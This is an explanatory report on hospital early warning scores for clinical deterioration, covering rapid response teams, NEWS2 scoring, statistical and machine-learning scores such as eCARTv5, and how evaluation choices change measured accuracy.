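# Early warning scores for clinical deterioration in hospitals and the studies that test them

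## Clinical deterioration and the purpose of early warning scores

Clinical deterioration is the decline of a patient on an ordinary hospital ward towards death, cardiac arrest or intensive care. An early warning score is a number that estimates the risk of this decline. Staff or computers calculate it repeatedly from the patient's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and other vital signs, and some scores also use laboratory results and nursing records. Hospitals use the scores mainly on general wards, where each nurse looks after several patients and hours can pass between sets of observations. When the score reaches a chosen level, a member of staff is supposed to come and assess the patient.

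An early warning score works if it picks out the right patients and if patients fare better when staff get the alerts. Picking out the right patients does not guarantee that the alerts will improve their outcomes.

Clinical deterioration is hard to identify in a database, so researchers count events with a recorded time. In 2024 Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, counted deaths on the ward and direct transfers from the ward to an intensive care unit (ICU) within 24 hours of a score. Of 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, 16,693 (4.6%) included such an event. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, studied nearly 2.9 million US admissions in three groups. Between 3.0% and 3.6% of patients moved from ward to ICU, and between 1.2% and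 1.5% died. The Australian researchers Jones, Dunbar and Bellomo (2012), in *Clinical deterioration in hospital inpatients*, instead counted patients whose vital signs were bad enough to justify an emergency call, and estimated a similar figure of about one ward patient in 25.

ICU transfer is an imperfect measure of illness because it is partly a decision. Within the Yale system, the share of stays with a transfer ranged from 1.3% to 5.5% across hospitals. The hospital with the highest share also had the oldest patients, which probably explains some of the gap, but doctors' habits and the number of free ICU beds may well explain some too.

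### Warning signs before a collapse

Hospitals had cardiac arrest teams from around 1970, which staff called once a patient had no pulse and had stopped breathing. About 80% of patients who arrest in hospital die, and Jones and colleagues note that this figure had hardly changed in fifty years. In the 1990s several groups reviewed the notes of patients who had arrested to see whether anyone could have foreseen the arrests.

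*Developing strategies to prevent inhospital cardiac arrest* (Franklin and Mathew, 1994) reviewed all 150 cardiac arrests on the general medical wards of a 1,000-bed public hospital over 20 months. Of these patients, 91% died in hospital. In 99 cases, a nurse or doctor had documented that the patient was getting worse within the six hours before the arrest. *Recognising clinical instability in hospital patients before cardiac arrest* (Buist, Jarmolowski and colleagues, 1999) counted both arrests and unplanned ICU admissions at a 300-bed teaching hospital during 1997, and found 122 events in 112 patients. The patients had been unstable for a median of 6.5 hours beforehand, and 62% of them died, compared with 2% of all admissions. Jones and colleagues report that up to 84% of patients in studies from this period had abnormal vital signs or new problems before the arrest. *What Evidence is Available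 on Rapid Response Systems Across Europe?* (Zamò, Fonda and colleagues, 2025) cites a lower figure of 59.4% with at least one abnormal vital sign one to four hours before the arrest, and only 13.4% with a severely abnormal one.

These findings launched the field, but they are weaker than they look because each study began with patients who had collapsed and looked backwards. Such studies can show how often warning signs came before a collapse, but not how often the same fast pulse or low blood pressure occurred in patients who went home a few days later, which a ward needs to know before it sends a team. They also can't show that earlier treatment would have saved anyone. Buist and colleagues wrote only that faster intervention "might provide a better outcome".

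The old records do show that the information was often available. *Implementation of a Rapid Response System in a University Hospital* (2026) describes the historical problem as hospitals having the warning signs but no reliable way to turn them into timely action.

### Rapid response teams

The remedy was a team that staff could call before a patient's heart stopped. Liverpool Hospital in Sydney adopted the first one in 1989, according to *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, and a published description followed in 1995. Australians call it a medical emergency team, Americans call it a rapid response team, and the British call it critical care outreach. This report uses "rapid response team" for any team of staff with critical care skills who come to a ward patient when called.

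In the original Australian model, the team consists of a critical care nurse and a trainee doctor from intensive care, emergency or general medicine. They aim to arrive within about five minutes. Ward staff call them when a vital sign crosses a set limit or the patient's consciousness changes. Many hospitals add a "staff member worried" criterion, so that a nurse can call without first persuading the patient's own doctors.

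The bedside work is fairly basic. In the 23 European studies that Zamò and colleagues reviewed, the usual tasks were managing the airway, giving oxygen, fluids and drugs, and resuscitating patients when needed. Visits typically lasted 25 to 35 minutes in the studies that timed them. Jones and colleagues report that about a third of calls involve end-of-life decisions, often at night and with doctors who have never met the patient. For some of these patients, the right response to deterioration is comfort care, and an alert could not and should not prevent their death.

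A rapid response team works within a larger rapid response system, which has four parts. One detects patients who need help and calls for it (the afferent limb), one answers the call (the efferent limb), and the other two handle administration and quality improvement. An early warning score belongs to the afferent limb, as one way of deciding when to call, alongside limits on single vital signs and worry about the patient.

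### The chain from measurement to treatment

An early warning score helps a patient only if staff measure the vital signs, a person or program computes the score, a high enough score triggers an alert, somebody responds, and the responder then gives a treatment that works. Smith (2010), in *In-hospital cardiac arrest*, proposed a similar "chain of prevention" for hospitals, with five links: staff education, monitoring, recognition, the call for help and the response.

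Early warning scores depend on ward observations, which Jones and colleagues describe as inconsistent and often incomplete. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* (2026) cites a small analysis of 49 unplanned ICU transfers that linked 46% of them to insufficient monitoring by nurses. A more sophisticated formula does not solve this problem. The most influential input in eCARTv5, the machine-learning score that Churpek and colleagues built, is the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours. One of the three health systems where they tested it had many more gaps in its breathing-rate trends, which suggests that staff there counted breaths less often.

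The steps after an alert can also fail. Staff do not always call the team when a patient meets the criteria, and late calls are associated with higher mortality, though patients who get a late call may differ in other ways. Among Franklin and Mathew's patients, a common failure was that a nurse did not tell a doctor that the patient's mental state had worsened. Other failures came later, when doctors did not order or correctly interpret a blood gas test for a patient struggling to breathe, or when ICU doctors moved a patient before stabilizing them. In the Buist study, doctors reviewed patients a median of two times during those 6.5 hours, and the patients still arrested or went to the ICU, so it is hard to see what one more alert would have added.

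If, hypothetically, each of the five links in the chain worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, 33% of deteriorating patients would receive effective treatment (0.8⁵). Replacing the score with a perfect one would raise this to 41% if the other four links stayed the same.

A correct alert is therefore not enough to help a patient. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (2025) argues that a useful score must add something to what is already clinically evident, and that staff must be able to act on it. A score that triggers an alert when the patient is already visibly grey and gasping may be accurate but useless. Defenders of rapid response systems often blame disappointing results on poor implementation, as *Performance of the efferent limb of a rapid response system* points out. They may be right, but unless researchers also recorded what happened at each step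 in detecting and responding to deterioration, a study that finds no benefit can't show whether the score was bad or staff ignored a good one.

### Measuring accuracy

A threshold is the score at or above which an alert goes out. Four of the usual measures of accuracy depend on where the hospital sets it.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of events that the score flagged.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-events that it left unflagged.
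- **Positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of alerts that the event then followed.
- **Lead time** is the time between the first alert and the event.

The UK's National Early Warning Score (NEWS) adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Churpek and colleagues applied it to 1.77 million past admissions. At a threshold of 5 points, its sensitivity was 49.7% and its positive predictive value (PPV) was 5.4%, with a median lead time of 17 hours. At 7 points, sensitivity fell to 28.0%, PPV rose to 9.9% and the median lead time fell to 3 hours. The higher threshold produced fewer false alarms, but it missed more patients and gave later warnings. Any score involves this trade-off, though a better score can miss fewer patients at the same false alarm rate.

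Edelson and colleagues sensibly recorded a lead time of zero hours for any event that the score never flagged, but their medians therefore mix late warnings with missing ones. A long lead time isn't always good, because a patient may look well when the nurse responds to an alert two days before the collapse.

To judge a score without picking a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen case, meaning a reading or patient followed by an event, has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the same 1.77 million admissions, NEWS reached 0.766, so it ranked about 77 of every 100 such pairs correctly, and eCARTv5 reached 0.834.

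External validation and calibration both concern whether a result will hold elsewhere. External validation means testing a finished score on patients from hospitals or periods that its builders did not use. Churpek and colleagues built eCARTv5 on data from Illinois and tested it on data from 21 hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and what then happens. If a score is well calibrated, about one in ten of the readings to which it assigns a 10% risk should precede an event.

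### Why most alerts are false

Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is the measure ward staff notice, and it depends heavily on how rare deterioration is. Suppose a hospital collects 10,000 readings, 100 of which precede deterioration. A score with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% flags 50 of those 100 readings, along with 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Of the 545 alerts, 50 are correct, so the PPV is about 9%.

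Now move the same score to a hospital with healthier patients, where only 50 of the 10,000 readings precede deterioration.

| | 100 readings precede deterioration | 50 readings precede deterioration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True alerts (50% sensitivity) | 50 | 25 |
| False alerts (95% specificity) | 495 | about 498 |
| All alerts | 545 | about 523 |
| PPV | 9.2% | 4.8% |

The score's PPV has nearly halved, even though the score, its sensitivity and its specificity are unchanged. Its AUROC would not change either, so a ward manager can learn little from a high AUROC about how many false alarms to expect. As a rule, a hospital cannot apply another hospital's PPV without checking how common the event is in both. Churpek and colleagues measured a PPV of 5.4% for NEWS at almost exactly 50% sensitivity, so the numbers in the example are plausible.

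When events are rare, reducing false alerts raises PPV far more than catching more events does. If the score in the first hospital caught all 100 events, PPV would rise to only about 17%, because the 495 false alerts would remain. If sensitivity stayed at 50% and specificity rose from 95% to 99.5%, about half of all alerts would be correct.

Whether 9% is too low depends on how much staff time each alert takes. Eleven alerts for each correct one is little work if the response is a nurse taking another set of observations. If a full team spent half an hour on every alert, each correct alert would take about five and a half hours of team time, and no hospital could keep that up for long. Edelson and colleagues warn that staff are likely to ignore a score with many false alarms, or that it may draw nurses and critical care beds away from patients who need them more. They also warn that a score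 that misses events can leave staff falsely reassured.

Researchers have tested the scores in several ways to answer different questions. Comparisons on stored records can show which score best ranks the same patients by risk. Prospective validation at new hospitals can show whether a score stays accurate on live data and unfamiliar patients. Calibration studies can show whether, across sites and years, about 10% of patients with a predicted 10% risk actually deteriorate. Studies of staff response track what staff do after an alert. Non-randomized outcome studies can show whether patients did better after a hospital switched its alerts on, but hospitals need randomized trials to show reliably whether the alerts caused the improvement.

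## How the scores are built

Some early warning scores are simple enough for a nurse to add up on paper. These points-based scores assign a fixed number of points to each abnormal vital sign, and a committee often decides how many. Other scores need a computer because they use a formula that researchers fitted to the records of past patients, which may take in dozens of measurements.

### Points-based scores

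The first early warning score appeared in 1997. Its best-known descendant, the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), followed in 2001. MEWS adds up points for pulse, breathing rate, temperature, level of consciousness and systolic blood pressure (the higher blood pressure number). In *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020) reviewed 95 studies that developed or tested a score. Of these, 43 tested MEWS, more than any other score.

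British hospitals adapted these scores in different ways, so staff who changed jobs had to learn a new system. To end this, the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, released NEWS as a single national score in 2012 and a revision, NEWS2, in 2017. According to the College's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), its working group chose six signs that hospitals already measured and added 2 points for any patient on extra oxygen. The group considered age, urine output and pain but left them out. It set the points using an analysis of hospital records, the normal ranges in existing scores and its members' clinical opinion. The College concedes that the evidence available at the time was "very limited and far from optimal".

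In its early case for NEWS, the College compared it with 33 older scores on the records of 35,585 admissions to a UK hospital, and NEWS did best. But the College also describes this as the database used to develop NEWS, so the comparison favoured it. Later tests in other hospitals are better evidence.

To score a patient with NEWS2, staff find the column for each measurement and add up the points at the top.

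| Sign | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breathing rate (per minute) | ≤8 | | 9–11 | 12–20 | | 21–24 | ≥25 |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 1 (%) | ≤91 | 92–93 | 94–95 | ≥96 | | | |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 2 (%) | ≤83 | 84–85 | 86–87 | 88–92, or ≥93 on air | 93–94 on oxygen | 95–96 on oxygen | ≥97 on oxygen |
| Air or oxygen | | oxygen | | air | | | |
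| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | ≤90 | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | | | ≥220 |
| Pulse (per minute) | ≤40 | | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–130 | ≥131 |
| Consciousness | | | | alert | | | newly confused, responds only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
| Temperature (°C) | ≤35 | | 35.1–36 | 36.1–38 | 38.1–39 | ≥39.1 | |

Scale 1 applies to most patients. Scale 2 is for people whose lungs clear carbon dioxide poorly, usually because of chronic lung disease. Doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of only 88–92% in these patients, because too much oxygen can make carbon dioxide build up dangerously.

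In 2017 the Royal College of Physicians added scale 2, a separate oxygen saturation scale for patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure, to its National Early Warning Score. Doctors had warned that the original score could encourage staff to give these patients too much oxygen. Under the 2012 rules, such a patient with an acceptable saturation of 90% on oxygen scored 3 for the saturation and 2 for the oxygen. That was enough for an urgent alert, and staff could lower the score by turning up the oxygen. On scale 2 the same patient scores 0 for the saturation and 2 for the oxygen.

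The 2017 revision also changed the alert rules. Originally, a 3 on any one sign triggered the same response as a total of 5. The College dropped this rule after an analysis found that it would raise staff workload by 40% and catch only 3% more bad outcomes. A single 3 now prompts an urgent review by a ward doctor. The total also catches patients with several moderate problems, who can reach 12 without scoring 3 on any sign.

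### One patient, two scores

A hypothetical patient scores 2 points for a breathing rate of 22, 1 for an oxygen saturation of 94%, 1 for a systolic pressure of 105, 2 for a pulse of 112 and 1 for a temperature of 38.4°C. Being alert and breathing room air add 0, so the total is 7. At 7, the College recommends an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, and usually a move to a unit with closer care.

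If the nurse had recorded a breathing rate of 20 for the same patient in the same condition, the total would be 5. That calls for an urgent review by a ward doctor or a nurse from the acute care team, who then decides whether to involve the critical care team.

A nurse who counts breaths for 30 seconds and doubles the result gets 20 a minute from ten breaths and 22 from eleven, so this patient's two points for respiratory rate depend on a single breath. According to *Current clinical methods of measurement of respiratory rate give imprecise values*, studies commonly find differences of 2 to 6 breaths a minute between observers. An error of up to 6 in either direction could put this patient's total anywhere from 5 to 8. Staff also seem to write down 18 or 20 as shorthand for "normal".

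NEWS2 is especially sensitive to this error because the score for a rising breathing rate jumps from 0 to 2, while the score for a rising pulse passes through 1. Other bedside rules have similar breathing-rate cut-offs. *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals* lists two that doctors use to screen for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One gives a point for a rate above 20 and the other for a rate of 22 or more.

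Automatic measurement might solve the problem, but the results so far conflict. *The completeness, accuracy and impact on alerts, of wearable vital signs monitoring* compared partial NEWS2 scores, calculated from four signs, at 613 moments in 41 patients. The median score was 1 with the usual methods and 4 with wearable sensors. One miscounted breath would not explain a gap that large, and the sensors may well have been wrong more often than the nurses. *Pilot study for the development of an automatically generated and wearable-based early warning system* found substantial agreement between wearable and conventional scores, but only 30.9% of the breathing-rate measurements it analysed were of high quality.

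Even when the measurements are perfect, converting them to points loses information. Breathing rates of 12 and 20 both score 0, while 20 and 21 differ by 2 points. The total reflects only the latest set of observations, so staff have to spot a worsening trend on the chart. Gerry and colleagues add that the total has no obvious link to a patient's risk, so a nurse can't convert a score of 7 into a percentage. But anyone can check the sum, and an ambulance crew can calculate it without a computer.

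### Building a statistical score

**Choosing what to predict.** Researchers first choose an event to predict and a prediction horizon, which is how far ahead to predict it. Gerry and colleagues examined 23 scores developed with regression or machine learning. The most common event was death (ten scores), followed by cardiac arrest (four), and the most common horizon was 24 hours (eight). Nine scores had a horizon of 30 days or the rest of the hospital stay. Gerry and colleagues object that scores with such long horizons identify people who are generally unwell, not those about to get worse.

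Cardiac arrest is an unambiguous event to predict, but it is rare. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) cites between 1.2 and 10 per 1,000 admissions. ICU transfers give a model more examples to learn from, but they partly reflect doctors' decisions.

The researchers then divide each stay into prediction times. Suppose a patient arrives on a ward at 8:00 on Monday, has observations every six hours, and moves to the ICU at noon on Wednesday. The stay becomes nine rows of data, the last at 8:00 on Wednesday. With a 24-hour horizon, the last four rows are cases, because the transfer came within 24 hours of them, and the first five are non-cases. A patient who goes home after a week adds about 28 non-cases.

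Of the 29 scores in the review that had some statistical basis, 15 used only one set of observations per patient, usually the first. That suits a score for assessing patients on arrival better than one that ward staff recalculate throughout a patient's stay.

Few rows in the data are complete, because a nurse may check only the pulse and blood pressure at 2:00, and the latest blood test may be from the previous morning. Researchers usually fill the gaps with the most recent value. Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) did this with about 50 kinds of measurement in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*. Their models predict which treatments a deteriorating patient needs, not who will deteriorate, but researchers prepare the data for warning scores in much the same way. A model may then treat a day-old measurement as if it were new.

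**Handling missing tests.** If nobody ordered a test, there is no earlier result to carry forward. Of the 25 development studies that mentioned missing data, 10 dropped incomplete records, which was the most common solution. This distorts a score because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so patients with complete records may be sicker than the rest.

Pulick and colleagues instead filled the gaps with the median value when the method could not handle missing values, and otherwise left them blank. Gerry and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, in which researchers fill each gap several times with plausible values predicted from the patient's other data, then combine the results. None of the studies that developed a score had done this.

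**Fitting the formula.** Fifteen of the 23 scores used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the event, the x's are the patient's measurements and the b's are the weights. A computer finds the weights whose predictions best match what happened to past patients. If the right-hand side is −4, the risk is 1.8%, and if a faster pulse raises it to −3, the risk is 4.7%.

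In this formula, each extra breath or heartbeat per minute changes the sum by the same amount in the same direction. This straight line fits badly because breathing too slowly is dangerous as well as breathing too fast. Researchers can replace the line with a curve, or add terms for combinations such as a fast pulse with low blood pressure. But only about a quarter of the scores in the review allowed for curves, and a similar share considered combinations. The most common approach was to divide measurements into bands first, as NEWS2 does.

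**Gradient boosting** can fit curves and combinations of measurements without the builders specifying them. It builds many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, and each new tree corrects the errors that remain. Suppose an event follows 2% of all readings. The model starts by predicting 2% for every reading. The first tree might then separate out readings with a breathing rate above 24 and an oxygen saturation below 92%. If 10% of those readings preceded an event, the prediction for that group was too low, and the model raises it by a fraction of the gap. The next tree is fitted to the remaining errors, and the process continues for perhaps hundreds of trees. The builders stop adding trees when predictions on patients outside the training data no longer improve, because further trees would start to fit chance patterns in the training data.

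The fitted score must then be tested on patients whose data were not used to fit it. All the rows from one patient must go in either the fitting data or the test data, because patterns specific to that patient could otherwise inflate the test results. Testing on separate hospitals or later years is harder and more realistic than testing on randomly chosen patients. Pulick and colleagues trained their models on 1,858 stays from three US health systems and tested them on 622 from a fourth.

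**Choosing a scale.** Finally, the builders convert the predicted probability into a number for staff. Innolitics' *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite (“eCART”)* (2024), which contains the record of the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance of eCARTv5, describes a scale from 0 to 100 based on specificity. A score of 93 means that roughly 93% of readings not followed by an event score lower, not that the patient has a 93% risk. The default thresholds are 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk, which should flag about 7% and 3% of readings not followed by an event. Staff also see the odds that a patient with that score will deteriorate within a day.

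### The main statistical scores

The best-known statistical scores differ more in what goes into them than in the event they predict.

| Score | Inputs | Method | Event predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rothman Index | 26 items: vital signs, blood tests, heart rhythm and nurses' physical assessments | sum of separate risk curves | death within a year of leaving hospital |
| Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) | age, vital signs, blood tests, nurses' assessments | regression | death, resuscitation or ICU transfer |
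| Advance Alert Monitor (Kaiser Permanente) | vital signs, blood tests, age, sex, long-term illness, time in hospital | logistic regression | ICU transfer or death on the ward within 12 hours |
| eCARTv5 | age and other demographic data, vital signs, blood tests, clinicians' records, 24-hour trends | gradient boosting | ICU transfer or death within 24 hours |
| DeepCARS | pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature | deep learning | cardiac arrest within 24 hours |
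| CONCERN | how often, when and what nurses record | logistic regression | death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, ICU transfer or rapid response call |

Unlike the other scores, the Rothman Index falls as a patient gets worse, and a healthy patient scores close to 100. Its builders calculated how much each abnormal value added to the risk of death within a year, summed the extra risks and subtracted the total from 100. A year is an oddly long horizon for a warning that should prompt action the same day, but according to the FDA's record of eCARTv5, the index was also validated against deaths within 24 hours.

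Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, designed its Advance Alert Monitor to recalculate every patient's risk hourly. Epic supplies the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) with its record system, which many US hospitals use. Because the EDI is proprietary, outsiders can't check how Epic built it, as they can with NEWS2, but they can compare its scores with patients' outcomes.

eCARTv5 calculates a new score whenever staff document a vital sign, and uses a measurement only after a nurse or another professional has confirmed it. This keeps out false readings from a loose sensor, but it ties the score to the nurses' schedule. If nobody visits a patient between midnight and 6:00, the score stays the same all night. Churpek and colleagues developed eCARTv5 on about 900,000 admissions to seven hospitals.

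DeepCARS, from the South Korean company VUNO, needs the least data. It uses deep learning, which passes the measurements through layers of simple calculations and adjusts thousands or millions of internal weights until the output matches past events. Such a network can take in a sequence of readings directly, while regression and boosted trees need somebody to summarize the sequence first. Kim and colleagues report an alert threshold of 90, roughly equivalent to a NEWS of 5. They tested DeepCARS in three hospitals without a rapid response team, where a score that needs only routine observations is most practical.

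More complex methods do not always perform better. Pulick and colleagues compared regression, boosted trees and a neural network that processes sequences on ten treatment-related prediction tasks. Boosted trees tended to do best, but no method came first on every task. Combining all the models usually matched or beat the best single model. These results may not carry over to predicting deterioration.

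### What trends and laboratory tests add

Trends can help distinguish patients whose current readings are the same. Suppose two patients both have a pulse of 105, but one has had that pulse since admission and the other's was 70 yesterday. NEWS2 gives each of them 1 point for pulse. A score that includes 24-hour trends can rate the second patient's risk higher. It can also take into account abnormal readings that have since returned to normal.

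For their boosted trees and regression, Pulick and colleagues calculated the lowest, highest and average values over 24 hours, as well as how much the readings varied and how fast they changed. They report that such summaries improved earlier warning scores. But trends are unreliable without regular measurements. If a patient's breathing rate is recorded only twice in a day and one reading is a guess, the calculated trend is mostly noise.

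Laboratory tests reveal problems that a bedside check can miss, such as failing kidneys or a rising white cell count in a patient whose pulse and blood pressure still look normal. The Royal College of Physicians nevertheless left blood tests out of NEWS2, noting that analysing blood takes time in hospital and may be impossible before the patient gets there.

How much the tests add to good bedside observations is less clear. The College cites research on patients with suspected infection in which a three-item bedside check predicted outcomes outside intensive care about as well as a full score with blood tests. This evidence concerns sepsis, not deterioration in general, but it makes DeepCARS's use of only four vital signs easier to defend. Tests may add more for patients who have been on the ward for days, because staff can compare a series of results.

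### Staff behaviour as an input

Nurses often notice that something is wrong before the vital signs change, and they respond by checking the patient more often, adding comments to the chart and writing more notes. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues turned this behaviour into a score in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (2021). From the past 12 hours of records, CONCERN uses how often nurses recorded vital signs and commented on them, the number and content of their notes, the drugs they gave "as needed" or withheld, and the timing of these actions.

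The team chose logistic regression because clinicians wanted to understand the score and because the hospital's computer systems could run it easily. Staff see a colour instead of a number. The team set the cut-offs so that 2–3% of patients on a unit are red and 20–25% are yellow, which means at increased risk but not yet clearly deteriorating. Patients stay grey until they have 12 hours of records.

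In earlier tests on old records, CONCERN identified patients about as well as MEWS and flagged them 42 hours earlier. However, if a patient is flagged red because a nurse has checked on them six times since breakfast, that nurse learns nothing new from the alert.

Rossetti and colleagues reply that the doctors may not know a nurse is worried, because they move between wards and rarely have time to read the nursing notes. On this view, CONCERN passes on a suspicion that nurses already have, and its value depends on how badly a hospital's nurses and doctors communicate. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that a long lead time on old records may overstate what the alert contributes. The nurse may have phoned the doctor during those 42 hours, and the researchers would need to rule that out.

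Staff behaviour is also an unstable input. The Royal College of Physicians recommends using the NEWS2 score to determine how often nurses check a patient. In a hospital that follows this advice, a score that counts checks would partly repeat NEWS2. Once staff can see the new score, they may check patients rated red more often, which would help keep those patients red. If nurses watch some groups of patients more closely than others, the score will reflect that difference. The CONCERN team tested its score for racial disparities and adjusted it to reduce demographic disparities.

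Staff judgment can also enter a score less openly, through records of treatments and tests. Pulick and colleagues left treatments out of their models' inputs because including them could inflate the results and let current practice shape the predictions. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects infection already. Even a blood test reflects some judgment, since someone chose to order it. Removing all staff judgment would mean removing most of the record, so it is more realistic to test whether a score still works in the hours before staff have acted.

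### Weaknesses in how researchers developed the scores

Gerry and colleagues rated all 95 studies at high risk of bias, mostly because of problems with the analysis, which they found in all but two. Many data sets were too small. A quarter of the development studies had fewer than six patients with an event for each candidate input, which makes it easy to mistake a chance pattern for a real one. A quarter of the external validations included fewer than 35 patients with an event, although the usual advice is at least 100. Only nine of the 23 regression and machine learning scores came with a complete formula that others could test.

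Twenty-three studies both developed a score and ran an external validation, but only five of them tested their new score on outside data. The other 18 tested somebody else's score on the data they had used to develop their own, which almost guarantees that the new score will look better.

Every study fails the review's assessment, so the review is of limited use for choosing between scores. A study can be rated high-risk for dropping incomplete records even if the score it describes works. The review does show that hospitals can't take the published accuracy of these scores at face value, and it also criticizes the claim that NEWS has been extensively validated.

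Newer work has answered some of these objections. eCARTv5 has a 24-hour horizon, and its study included far more patients than the typical study in the review. Churpek and colleagues tested it both on old records from other hospitals and on new admissions. The FDA's record describes another test on 205,946 stays from 2023 and 2024, although these came from the same three health systems as the old records. Pulick and colleagues reserved an entire health system for testing, which is close to what the review recommends for large data sets.

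Pulick and colleagues still filled in missing values with medians, not multiple imputation. Hundreds of boosted trees are harder to publish and inspect than a table of points, and a commercial developer has little reason to make them public. NEWS2's scoring is public, but its points have not changed since 2017, while its role has grown. According to Primary Care Notebook's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)*, the UK's official sepsis guidance now uses NEWS2 thresholds to grade a patient's risk and set the deadlines for antibiotics.

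## How validation studies measure a score that keeps updating

Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM), which Epic supplies with its hospital record system to warn staff of sepsis, gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. A patient who stays for three days gets 288 scores, but usually develops sepsis once or not at all. To calculate sensitivity or an AUROC, researchers have to decide which of the 288 scores to compare with that outcome, and their choice can make the same model look excellent or barely useful.

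In an encounter-level analysis, researchers keep one score per hospital stay or emergency visit, usually the highest, and count the encounter as flagged if that score reaches the threshold. In a prediction-level analysis, they keep every score and check whether the event followed each one within a set time, called the prediction horizon.

Suppose a score of 25 triggers an alert. A patient scores 40 on Monday morning, drops to 10 by the evening, and rises to 30 at noon on Wednesday, four hours before sepsis begins. An encounter-level analysis counts this stay as a single success. A prediction-level analysis with an eight-hour horizon counts the high scores on Wednesday afternoon as true positives, Monday's high scores as false positives, and the low scores between 8:00 and noon on Wednesday as misses.

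Prediction-level analysis gives more weight to sicker patients because nurses check them more often, especially if the hospital uses a score to decide how often to check. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Are observation selection methods important when comparing early warning score performance?*, tested whether this distorts comparisons between scores. They measured how well 35 published scores predicted death within 24 hours, using all 1,564,143 sets of vital signs, then one random set per stay, then the set closest to a random moment in each stay.

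AUROCs were higher with one set of vital signs per stay, and the difference was significant for many scores, including NEWS. The ranking of the scores hardly changed: only a score that included age moved significantly, and NEWS always came first. The counting method therefore seems to matter little for choosing between scores that use the same vital signs, but it does affect how accurate each score appears.

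Another option is to count only the first alert in each stay. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, tried this on Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor, with an alert at a predicted risk of 4%. Of the 406,987 hourly scores that reached the threshold, 28,879 (7.1%) were followed by ICU transfer or death within 12 hours. Of the 61,753 first alerts, 8,351 (13.5%) were followed by either event at any later point in the stay. The second percentage is higher partly because it leaves out repeat alerts on the same patients and partly because it has no 12-hour limit.

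### The Tufts study

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analyzed the same patients at both the encounter level and the prediction level. They used all 31,951 eligible emergency and inpatient encounters at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston between mid-August and the end of October 2024. ESM version 2 was running in silent mode, so staff never saw its scores, and the hospitals had not tuned it to their own patients. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 encounters (3.3%), and 72.4% of these cases began within 12 hours of arrival.

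For the encounter-level analysis, the team took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients without sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%. The score flagged about 650 of the 1,049 encounters with sepsis and about 3,830 of the 30,902 without it, for a PPV of 14.5%.

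The prediction-level analysis started two hours after each patient's arrival. Every hour, the team took the patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated the AUROC and PPV for each hour and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%.

The number of false alerts for each true one follows from the PPV:

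false alerts per true alert = (1 − PPV) / PPV

The number of false positives per true positive is 0.855 / 0.145, or about 6, at the encounter level and 0.96 / 0.04, or 24, at the prediction level. Tuttle and colleagues call the higher number probably unsustainable in routine care. But the two figures count different things. A patient whose score stays above 25 for ten hours adds one flagged stay at the encounter level and about ten positive readings at the prediction level. A sensible hospital would not page a nurse ten times for that patient, so the workload probably lies between the two figures.

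Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (the C-statistic is another name for the AUROC), recommend reporting sensitivity alongside PPV, the number of alerts per day or the number of patients staff must assess to find one event (1 / PPV). They compare two hypothetical scores. The first has an AUROC of 0.93, but even at its highest PPV, staff must assess nine patients to find one event. A busy hospital might well prefer the second, which has an AUROC of only 0.88 but can be set so that about one alert in three is correct while still catching 70% of events.

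### Bias in the encounter-level result

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the encounter-level AUROC is biased. To choose a septic patient's score, the researchers had to know when sepsis began, which nobody on the ward knows in advance. The eight-hour window also excludes any false alarms the patient set off earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis had little time to set off false alarms, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

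Sensitivity and specificity are still meaningful individually when researchers calculate them this way. Sensitivity is the share of septic patients whom the score flagged in the last eight hours, and specificity is the share of other patients whom it never flagged. But the AUROC combines sensitivity over eight hours with specificity over a whole stay, which doesn't match any clinical decision.

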